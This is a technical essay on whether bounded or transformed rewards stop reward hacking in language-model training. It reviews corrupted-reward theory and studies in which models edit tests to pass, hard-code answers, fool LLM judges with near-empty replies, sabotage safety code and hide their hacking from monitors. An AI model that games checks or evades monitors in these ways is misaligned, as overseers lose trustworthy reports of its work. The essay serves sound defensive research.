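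The example is sensitive to small changes in the reward. If the reward were 62% true value instead of 60%, the best answer would score highest and the limit would be 0.9. Gans also proves that when the reward equals true acceptability, training with a KL penalty can't lower any objective that rises with acceptability, so the spurious feature causes the whole loss. The example shows that a reward can be bounded, strongly correlated with quality and still harmful to optimise, but not how often this happens. Kwa and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in real reward models, where outputs with large errors may have features that people dislike.

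Where practical, Gans prefers to leave the base policy unchanged and select among several sampled answers, because the selection rule is easy to change later. This doesn't avoid the hack if the selection uses the same faulty reward. Best-of-4 reaches an acceptability of 0.844, but with best-of-100 the sampled answers include a hack 87% of the time, and acceptability falls to 0.47.

### Corrupted rewards between 0 and 1

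*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that, without assumptions about the errors, an agent cannot work out which maximum-reward outputs are hacks. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states, each with a true reward (V here) and an observed reward (U), both between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. For example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot observes the maximum reward there even though the true reward may be zero. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best agent that knows the environment.

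Suppose that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Then every environment has a counterpart in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The robot, for example, can't learn from its sensor whether the shower reward or the cake-baking reward is false. The agent must therefore behave identically in both environments, and because its two true rewards add up to 1 at every step, it can't do well in both. The worst-case regret of every policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

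Everitt and colleagues then assume that at most q of the states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always within some small distance of the true one, but all their motivating examples violate this. The guarantee based on the range R of the error needs an assumption of that kind. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states then have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have one of 0.9 or more.

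Even so, with as few as two corrupt states among n, an agent that maximises the observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which for 100 states is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly. It cannot check which states are corrupt, so it settles in a state where it expects the true reward to be highest, and in some environments that state is corrupt.

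### Choosing at random among high scores

Everitt and colleagues get a much better result with an agent that doesn't try to maximise observed reward. Their quantilising agent, based on Jessica Taylor's 2016 work, visits every state, then picks a random state with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Clipping the reward at δ with β close to zero gives the same behaviour if the base policy draws states uniformly. The bound on this agent's regret is therefore also a guarantee about the value of outputs whose reward reaches the clip.

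Take 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, and δ = 0.968. By assumption, at least 3.2% of the states, or about 32, are worth 0.968 or more. The agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3.2% of the time, and otherwise earns at least 0.968. Its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968 = 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. In general, with N states the regret is at most

1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)),

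and the best choice is δ = 1 − √(q/N). A lower δ dilutes the corrupt states with more honest ones but guarantees less from each.

| Corrupt states | Best δ | True reward, at least | Regret, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The hard prompt has the same share of hacks as the top row, 0.1%, but its trained policy gets only 0.003 out of 3. Everitt's bound depends on good states being plentiful, and on the hard prompt they are one in a million. Everitt and colleagues also conclude that success depends on how many corrupt solutions there are relative to good ones. They concede that an agent can rarely stay in whatever state it likes, but think a weaker version of the plentiful-rewards assumption may hold in many practical settings.

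The average value of the outputs that earn the maximum reward also depends on whether one samples over actions or states. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of almost 1, and every other action leads to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 100 actions, a base policy that picks actions at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time. A clip that ties the two states leaves this unchanged, so the outputs at the ceiling have an average true reward of about 0.01. A quantilising agent that chooses evenly between the two states gets about 0.5. A language model's base policy assigns probabilities to texts, so a hack that works in ten thousand wordings has ten thousand chances to appear. Sampling evenly over kinds of answer would require a list of the kinds, which nobody has. Everitt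 and colleagues also define a quantilising agent for environments where it can't stay in one state, but describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each, and the remaining tiles had 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The quantilising agent used thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each threshold admits only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, so the agent's expected reward is easy to calculate if it chooses uniformly among them.

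| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilising agent (range over thresholds) | Expected from a uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises the observed reward, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent matched the prediction with two or four goal tiles but fell well short of it with one, and the paper doesn't explain the shortfall. Results varied enormously between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns no true reward for the rest of the run.

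Extra information helps more than choosing at random. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, in which case a majority vote must be right. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much reward standing in the shower should earn. Transforming the sensor's reading can't supply this information.

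### An agent that is never quite certain

A language model's reward is usually a fixed function of its text, so once an answer earns the maximum, no change can raise its reward. An agent acting in an uncertain world reaches the maximum only with some probability, which it can usually try to raise. Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "infrastructure profusion". *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the chapter, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, which always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. If its utility is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.9% sure, one more count might make it 99.99% sure. The gain is tiny, but if counting carries no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop.

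Three years earlier, Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, had described the same obsessive counting and considered an agent designed to avoid it. This agent, a satisficer, only needs its expected utility to reach a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and the target is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made 10. Armstrong argues that a satisficer isn't safe either if it can modify itself. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's, so becoming a maximiser is an easy way for the agent to reach its target.

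A commenter described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximiser to meet its target. On a game show, the agent tosses a coin. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 would take the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so its expected total would be 9, which meets the target.

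Other commenters objected to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer, which caps the expected number of paperclips, min(E[paperclips], 9). Such an agent would be content with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. An agent that caps the count before averaging, E[min(paperclips, 9)], would refuse that gamble, just as applying a sigmoid to each output, rather than to the average, removes the incentive for rare enormous scores. On the game show it would value 9 and 10 equally and have no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong agreed but pointed out that this agent already maximises a bounded utility. The counting problem therefore remains, because the agent's expected utility stays below 9 while it has any doubt about the count. Requiring the expected utility never to fall below the target doesn't work either because, as one commenter noted, the agent could satisfy that rule by blinding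 itself or switching itself off so that no bad news arrives.

The argument assumes that the agent can make the reward more certain without penalty, but a KL penalty discourages the change in behaviour this requires. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 if its sensor reports a clean room and 0 otherwise. Cleaning earns the reward with probability 0.99, because the sensor sometimes errs. Tampering with the sensor earns it with probability 0.9999, and the base policy tampers one ten-thousandth as often as it cleans. Optimisation with KL coefficient β multiplies the ratio of tampering to cleaning by exp(0.0099/β). At β = 0.05 this factor is 1.2, and tampering stays very rare. At β = 0.001 it is about 20,000, and the robot tampers twice as often as it cleans. If tampering could instead earn a reward of 30, it would become more common than cleaning once β fell below about 3.1, compared with 0.0011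 under the bounded reward. The bound therefore greatly weakens the incentive to tamper, but still favours whatever produces the maximum most reliably. This matters only for agents that actually pursue their reward, which training doesn't guarantee.

### When a good base policy is enough

The best defence of bounded rewards is that developers rarely start from a bad base policy. Hacks usually exploit a particular flaw, and a policy that hasn't yet been optimised against the reward seldom finds one by chance. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that an agent may need very deliberate sequences of actions to hijack its own reward signal. They also note that in the racing game where an agent exploited the reward without completing the course, the exploit earned only about 20% more than a winning strategy. A quantilising agent that gave up that 20% could probably choose from many winning strategies.

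The defence has to hold on each prompt, because an average across prompts can hide failures. Suppose 90% of prompts are like the easy one and 10% are like the hard one. Across all prompts, 98.9% of the base policy's ceiling outputs are good, because the easy prompts produce nearly all of them. But after training with a clip at 3 and a small β, the policy hacks on 10% of prompts, and mean true value is 2.7 out of 3. This happens because the KL penalty preserves the proportions within each prompt, and training weights every prompt equally, however rarely the base policy reached the ceiling on it.

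It also relies on the penalty being effective. In a finite training run, the policy learns from the maximum-reward outputs it happens to sample. On the easy prompt, 9,999 in 10,000 of these are good answers, so a typical run may never sample a hack. On the hard prompt, the first one sampled is a hack 99.9% of the time, and once training has made that hack common, the policy is unlikely ever to sample a good answer.

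The calculations treat each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. What it learns on easy prompts may make good answers more common on hard ones, which is the most hopeful possibility for bounded rewards. But the hack could also spread from hard prompts to easy ones. If training on hard prompts raised the hack's base probability on the easy prompt from one in a million to 1%, the hack would be as common there as the good answer, and the average value of the outputs that earn the maximum reward would fall from 3 to 1.5.

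The defence therefore works best on tasks the base policy already solves fairly often, where training mainly makes it more consistent, and worst on tasks it almost never solves, where developers have the most to gain from training. A more capable base policy might solve more of those tasks, but Everitt and colleagues expect agents that are better at optimising rewards to be better at exploiting corrupt ones too, so the ratio of good answers to hacks could rise or fall.

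## What pass/fail rewards show

Some rewards are bounded without any transformation. Developers can test a language model's program with unit tests, which are small checks on what the program does, or compare its answer to a mathematics problem with a known one. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. Sometimes a second language model decides the score. No output can earn an extreme score, so any hacking under these rewards comes from worthless outputs that pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that people often assume such checks are robust against hacking.

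An order-preserving transform of a pass/fail reward can change only the gap between its two values, which has the same effect on the tilted policy as changing β. At small β, mean true value depends only on how many of the passing outputs are good, as it does for a clipped reward.

The studies below can show whether hacks become dominant even when the reward has a fixed maximum. Their rates don't estimate how often ordinary training produces hacks, because the researchers chose or built tasks with a known loophole. The studies also cannot show whether the maximum reduced hacking, because none of them trained a model on the same task with an unbounded reward. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid trials do make that comparison, but only for learned preference scores.

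### Tests that a model can edit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the true value is as easy to measure as the reward. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives a puzzle file and a test file and can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes. The researchers separately check its answer against the original puzzle and keep that result out of training. A hack is an output that passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

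The researchers first trained eight open models on this reward with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it could not find an answer.

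The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. The rate then rose to 80–90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 96.3% of outputs were hacks when the model always chose its most probable next token, and 85.0% were hacks when it sampled normally. Every hack passes the test, so at least 96.3% of the passing outputs in the first case were hacks, compared with 1.2% of the passing solutions in the fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1-8B, given the same fine-tuning, hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

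The tilting formula cannot account for all of this growth. It keeps the ratio of hacks to correct solutions on each puzzle the same, but Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking spread. The main reason is probably that an edit to the test file works on every puzzle, while each correct solution works on only one, so what a model learns from one successful hack carries over to all the others. The study did not isolate this effect.

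The number of hacks in the fine-tuning data still mattered. In another experiment, the researchers kept the data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were. Llama 3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in all three cases, and the share of hacks affected only how quickly it got there.

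The models also cheated more on tasks outside their training. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They measured the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests, using a language model whose labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Countdown raised the share from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On HumanEval the models cheated by copying expected results into their code instead of editing the test.

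A hack's true value may be negative rather than zero if training on hacks leads to harmful behavior elsewhere. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports runs in which the share of worthless outputs also grew. After training, a checker accepted more answers, but fewer were correct. If the checker accepted every correct answer, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong before training and 98% were wrong afterwards. If it rejected some correct answers, both percentages were higher.

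### When hacks take over

How quickly hacks come to dominate depends on details of the training run that the reward scale does not affect. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. An output earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full tests or a weaker check, for a maximum of 3.5. The weaker check had one of two deliberate loopholes. The "overwrite" version ran a test function that the model could write itself, and the "lazy" version ran only the examples printed in the problem. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks.

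In the lazy version, a hack passes every printed example and fails every other test, so it earns the maximum reward. At onset, at least half of the maximum-reward outputs are therefore worthless. In the overwrite version, the hack label also covers working solutions that include a rigged test function and rigged attempts that fail, so the hacking rate overstates the share of maximum-reward outputs that are worthless.

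Models with a higher hacking rate before training did not reliably reach onset earlier. Onset for the same starting model also varied widely with the learning rate, the problem order and the number of outputs sampled per problem. Sampling more outputs per problem made onset earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that a rare hack has to appear before training can reinforce it. If one output in a thousand is a hack, a training step with 16 problems has a 23% chance of including a hack with 16 outputs per problem, and a 64% chance with 64 outputs per problem.

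With pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes. If one output in a group of 16 passes, its standardised advantage is √15 (3.87). If 12 pass, each passing output gets 0.58. A hack that is the only pass on a hard problem therefore gets almost seven times the advantage of a correct solution to an easy problem. This may help explain why hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that the easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found.

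The lazy version also tests whether outputs with equal rewards keep their original proportions. At first, the outputs that passed only the printed examples were mostly ordinary wrong programs, and far fewer had hard-coded answers. Both kinds earned the maximum reward, so at the exact KL-penalised optimum the ordinary wrong programs would have stayed more common on each problem. Instead, hard-coding came to dominate. The KL coefficient was usually 0.001, while passing earned 3 points, and a penalty that weak does little to preserve the original proportions.

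Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that tracks how likely each problem is to draw a correct answer, a hack or something else. It learns from real runs how an outcome on one problem shifts these probabilities on all the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset of hacking for eight training set-ups of the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up had an error of 23.5%. SimHack's accuracy supports the idea that hacks spread between problems, but a model without that effect might also have predicted well, and the paper does not test one.

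### Language models as judges

Developers sometimes ask a language model whether an answer matches a reference solution, because unit tests and exact answer checks don't suit open-ended answers. The reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run with such a judge collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently accepted them. The researchers don't report what share of accepted answers was worthless, but by the end it must have been nearly all. The KL divergence surged at the same time, so the policy had moved far from its starting point.

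To measure the weakness, they gave many judges ten near-empty answers to questions from five sets. Some answers were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were opening phrases, one of which appeared in several languages. None contained a solution, so every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Acceptance, average over ten answers and five question sets | Highest acceptance for one answer on one set |
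|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the near-empty answers 87.6% of the time on average. A policy that solved 80% of the problems could therefore raise its reward by giving near-empty answers to all of them. One fixed answer works for most questions, so this kind of hack spreads particularly easily. Among the competent Qwen judges, acceptance was lowest at 7 to 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest acceptance overall, but it was also a very poor judge of real answers.

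All the judges in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not accept these answers. The example still shows how a reward that never exceeds 1 can lead a policy to a very rare output with no value.

### When correct solutions fail

So far the errors have let bad outputs pass. A test can also reject good ones, which makes hacks a larger part of what passes. If a test accepts a fraction a of the correct solutions and every hack, the share of hacks among passing outputs is

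h / (a·g + h),

where g and h are the probabilities of correct solutions and hacks. With g = 5% and h = 0.1%, the share is 2.0% when a = 1, 16.7% when a = 0.1 and 100% when a = 0.

Audits of benchmarks give some idea of how common such tests are. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software-repair tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests demanded implementation details so specific that they rejected many correct solutions. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. But even if every other task is sound, the overly specific tests affect about 49 tasks, or 10% of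 the 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Both audits concern tests for measuring finished models, and tests for training rewards could be better or worse.

Suppose that 10% of the tasks in a training set are faulty, with tests that reject every correct solution, and that before training, 5% of outputs on every task are correct solutions and 0.1% are hacks. Hacks then make up 2.2% of all passing outputs, hardly more than without the faulty tests. With a small β, the exact best policy hacks 2.0% of the time on the sound tasks and 100% of the time on the faulty ones, so 11.8% of its outputs are hacks. This roughly fivefold increase has the same cause as in the earlier mix of easy and hard prompts. Overly specific tests usually accept some correct solutions, so in practice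 a 10% rate of such tests would have a smaller effect.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured directly whether models hack such tasks. It used coding tasks from existing benchmarks, with tests that a language model had altered to contradict the task description. In one version a single expected result was wrong, and in the other a new test conflicted with an existing one. A model can pass only by violating the description, so every passing output is a cheat. The models could read and edit the tests, but they had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone.

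GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repair tasks with one wrong expected result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming problems with one wrong expected result. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model must understand the code before it can cheat.

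These rates are for finished models from 2025, so they don't show how hacking changes during training. Some cheats may also still be useful, such as a program that is correct except for one special case. But the rates show that a strong model will often satisfy a faulty test it can see, and training with a pass/fail reward would reinforce those outputs.

### What lowered the rate

The studies tried many remedies. The table gives the rate of hacking, or of accepting near-empty answers, without and with each change.

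| Change | Study | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks from the fine-tuning data | Khalifa and colleagues | From 80–90% in training to near zero |
| Penalise detected hacks | Khalifa and colleagues | From 80–90% in training to below 20% |
| Hide the tests from the model | Zhong and colleagues | Near zero |
| Let the model stop and report a faulty task | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% |
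| Give stricter instructions on short problems | Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 from 92% to 1% |
| Add 20,000 empty answers to a judge's training data | Zhao and colleagues | From 1.1% to 0.1% |
| Leave the question out of the judge's prompt | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic, from 62.3% to 50.1% on general questions |
| Ask the judge to reason, and take a majority of five votes | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4% |
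| Choose the order of problems by simulation | Deng and colleagues | Onset 96.6% later on average |

None of these changes works by compressing the reward scale. Retraining the judge and shortening its prompt changed which outputs earn a 1. Hiding the tests made it much harder for the model to write a program that fits them. Clean fine-tuning data, stricter instructions and a way to stop changed which outputs the model produces. The order of problems changed only when hacking began, although Deng and colleagues also found 4.7% more correct, hack-free answers before that point. Taking several votes was the least reliable remedy. All five votes came from the same model, so they probably shared its errors. A panel of different checkers might do better.

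Reducing hacking can also reduce how many problems a model solves. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction not to edit the tests, hacking fell, but the model solved no puzzles. With a milder instruction, it solved about 40%. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data gave the best result, about 78%. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored it, but a model that can read a test can still write a program that treats the tested case specially.

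The penalty comes closest to a change of scale, because it lowers the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p = 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. But the reward alone can't be used to detect hacks, since correct solutions and hacks both score 1 before the penalty. Here the researchers could easily detect hacks by comparing files, because every hack changes a file.

A hack still earns more reward than an honest failure unless p is 1. With GRPO, the size of p below 1 matters only when the model sometimes solves the task honestly. In a group of eight outputs with two hacks and six failures, standardising the rewards gives each hack an advantage of 1.73 at every p below 1, because the group has only two different rewards. If a correct solution replaces one of the failures, each hack's advantage is 1.29 with no penalty, 1.07 at p = 0.25 and 0.19 at p = 0.75, while the correct solution's rises from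 1.29 to 2.50. This fits Khalifa and colleagues' finding that larger penalties worked better, since their model could solve most of the puzzles. A partial penalty would do much less on tasks that a model almost never solves.

Detection is also harder outside a puzzle with two files. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot the hacks in their transcripts. The models caught 86% to 89% on the short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the software-repair tasks. Some of the missed hacks came with plausible excuses, such as a need for compatibility with older code. A penalty lowers the reward only for the hacks that the detector catches, so training favours the ones it misses. Deng and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained against a monitor learned to hide their hacking from it.

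## How to check a transformed reward

Developers can run two of the checks below before training and two while it runs. The last two cost more because they need an independent judge of quality, but only they can show whether the outputs at the ceiling are good. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the usual training curves are not enough because the reward rises and the KL divergence stays within its limit both in a healthy run and in one where reward hacking has begun. According to the paper, production teams often skip a separate quality evaluation or run it only on the final model.

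### Does the optimiser use the size of the reward?

An order-preserving transform does not improve best-of-n selection or filtering by a score threshold. DPO learns directly from pairs of answers and has no reward to transform, so Fu and colleagues could not apply their sigmoid to it.

To test any other optimiser, developers can apply the transform to a stored batch of scores and recompute whatever the optimiser derives from them, such as the tilting weights or the GRPO advantages. If these numbers don't change, the transform has no effect, and any improvement in a later run must come from something else. This test is inferred rather than taken from a published study, but it can use published methods. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and computed both best-of-n and, by reweighting the responses, the tilted policy from the same pool. Developers can repeat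 this calculation with transformed scores without training anything.

They should also look up the KL coefficient in their software. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training program, gives a default of zero. With that setting, nothing keeps tied outputs in the proportions they had under the base policy. The program logs the KL divergence only when the coefficient is above zero, so by default there is no record of how far the policy has moved.

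### Does the bound survive the rest of the program?

GRPO standardises rewards within each group after the transform, which can undo the transform's effect. A simple test is to feed the training code a group of seven rewards of 0.9997 and one of 1. Without division by the standard deviation, the top output's advantage is about 0.0003. An advantage above 1 means the code divides by the group's own standard deviation. Hugging Face's program has settings for both remedies discussed earlier, leaving out the division and using the whole batch's standard deviation.

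When an agent earns rewards over many steps, developers should add up the rewards in each episode and check that no total exceeds the intended ceiling. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes audits of reinforcement learning across 147 environments, lists two errors that could cause a total above the ceiling. Some sessions might have more than one final result, or the program might accept another result after the final one. Either error could give an agent the maximum reward twice.

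The same audits look for rewards that are infinite or not valid numbers. Developers need to run this check before the transform, because a clip turns an infinite score into c and a sigmoid turns it into 1, which makes a numerical bug look the same as an excellent answer.

### Does the raw score keep climbing?

Fu and colleagues plot the reward model's raw score next to the win rate, including in runs that train on the sigmoid. If the raw score keeps rising after the transformed reward has levelled off, the policy is still moving towards extreme outputs. Raising the raw score from 3 to 6 points above the reference adds only 0.045 to a sigmoid reward.

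A few hacks may barely change the mean, so developers should log high percentiles too. Suppose every output is the good answer from the three-output example, and then 1% become the hack. The mean sigmoid reward rises by 0.0005 and the mean raw score from 3 to 3.27, but the 99.5th percentile of the raw score rises from 3 to 30. Hugging Face's program logs each reward function separately and adds them up with weights, so developers can log the raw score by including it as a second reward function with a weight of zero. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the manual for another training program, similarly calls the unnormalised success rate of each episode the most useful signal for robot tasks.

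A raw score can rise without anything being wrong. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, the raw score and the win rate rose together, and the run without a sigmoid finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. A developer therefore needs to check whether the score still tracks quality. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends monitoring the relationship between the proxy and an independent measure of quality, and treating it as an incident if the proxy rises while the relationship weakens, even if no threshold has been crossed. This check needs fresh outputs from the current policy, because a fixed reward model gives old outputs the same scores throughout training, so their correlation with quality cannot weaken.

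### How many outputs reach the ceiling?

The share of outputs at the ceiling should start near its base-policy value, which is 1% for a clip at the 99th percentile, and rise as the policy improves. With a smooth transform, developers can instead count outputs whose reward is within β of the maximum. The most suspicious pattern is probably a sudden rise on prompts that the base policy almost never solved, so developers should keep a separate count for each prompt or type of task.

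Existing software logs a related number, the share of groups in which every output earned the same reward. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, the manual for a program that trains image generators, treats a value that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen task difficulty. It adds that the average spread of rewards within groups usually starts to fall earlier. With groups of eight and similar prompts, about 92% of outputs must be at the ceiling for half the groups to be entirely at the ceiling, since 0.917⁸ is about 0.5. The share also includes groups in which every output fails, so it can't replace a count of outputs at the ceiling.

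Outputs can also pile up below the ceiling. According to *Avalon-M1*, a large cluster of sessions at one exact score usually means the agent has found a constant answer that always earns that score.

A short trial run can help predict failures before full training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models against seven kinds of deliberately weakened checker while an exact checker measured the true reward. An audit of each weakened checker, combined with a short pilot measuring how often its reward saturated, predicted which kind of failure the full run would show.

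### Are the outputs at the ceiling any good?

A reward curve cannot show whether the outputs are good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get identical scores from a flawed proxy. People or a stronger evaluator therefore have to judge a random sample of the outputs.

Suppose a share p of the outputs at the ceiling are hacks. The chance that n random outputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so the sample needed to rule out a share above p is

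n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

A sample of 299 with no hacks supports an upper limit of 1% on the hack rate at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% requires a sample of 2,995 (2.9957/0.0010005, rounded up). If the sample contains one or two hacks, it has to be larger to support the same limit.

| Hacks found | Sample for an upper limit of 1% | Sample for an upper limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
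| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

At two minutes each, 2,995 outputs would take one person about 100 hours.

An upper limit of 1% on the hack rate is of little use for hard prompts. If a developer reads 300 base-policy outputs to one prompt before training and finds no hacks, hacks could still make up 1% of the outputs. If good answers make up only 0.1%, there could be ten hacks for every good answer. On the hard prompt described earlier, where the hack has a base probability of 0.1%, a sample of 300 contains no hack 74% of the time, yet the trained policy hacks almost always. Sampling the trained policy's outputs at the reward ceiling would expose the problem at once, but only if the sample includes that prompt. If such prompts make up 0.5% of the training set, a sample of 300 outputs from 300 random prompts misses all of them 22% of the time.

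The outputs should also come from as many prompts as possible. If each prompt's outputs at the ceiling are either all hacks or all good, then 3,000 outputs from 100 prompts carry only as much information as 100 independent outputs, and finding no hacks gives an upper limit of 3%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, trained a model on programming tasks with weak tests, and 8.82% of the rewarded outputs failed a stronger set of tests. An audit of 2,821 such outputs confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. The others included timeouts and adequate programs that a defective stronger test had rejected. Because the errors clustered by task, the 2,821 outputs carried roughly as much information as 66 independent ones, and the 95% interval ran from 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the outputs as independent would have given about 45.7% to 49.4%.

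A small audit leaves a checker's true error rate uncertain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) audited programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. Of 101 outputs that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid. The paper found no sign of reward hacking, but two errors in 101 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. It also audited 76 rejected outputs and found that two were valid. Auditing rejected outputs is worthwhile because when a checker rejects good answers, hacks become a larger share of what passes. Developers can also test a checker with invented cases before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this and cautions that zero false acceptances among those cases does not mean zero among all possible outputs.

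A judge that misses hacks makes the limit too optimistic. Zhong and colleagues' monitor models caught as few as 42% of the hacks in software repair. At that detection rate, the same limit would require about 7,100 clean outputs instead of 2,995. Human labels are also noisy. Fu and colleagues had two co-authors label 200 comparisons that GPT-5-nano had judged. The two labellers put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%, but they agreed with each other on only 78% of the comparisons. That level of agreement is enough to confirm an average near 70%, but far too low to detect a 1% rate of hacks. Annotators would probably agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether an answer does what the prompt asked.

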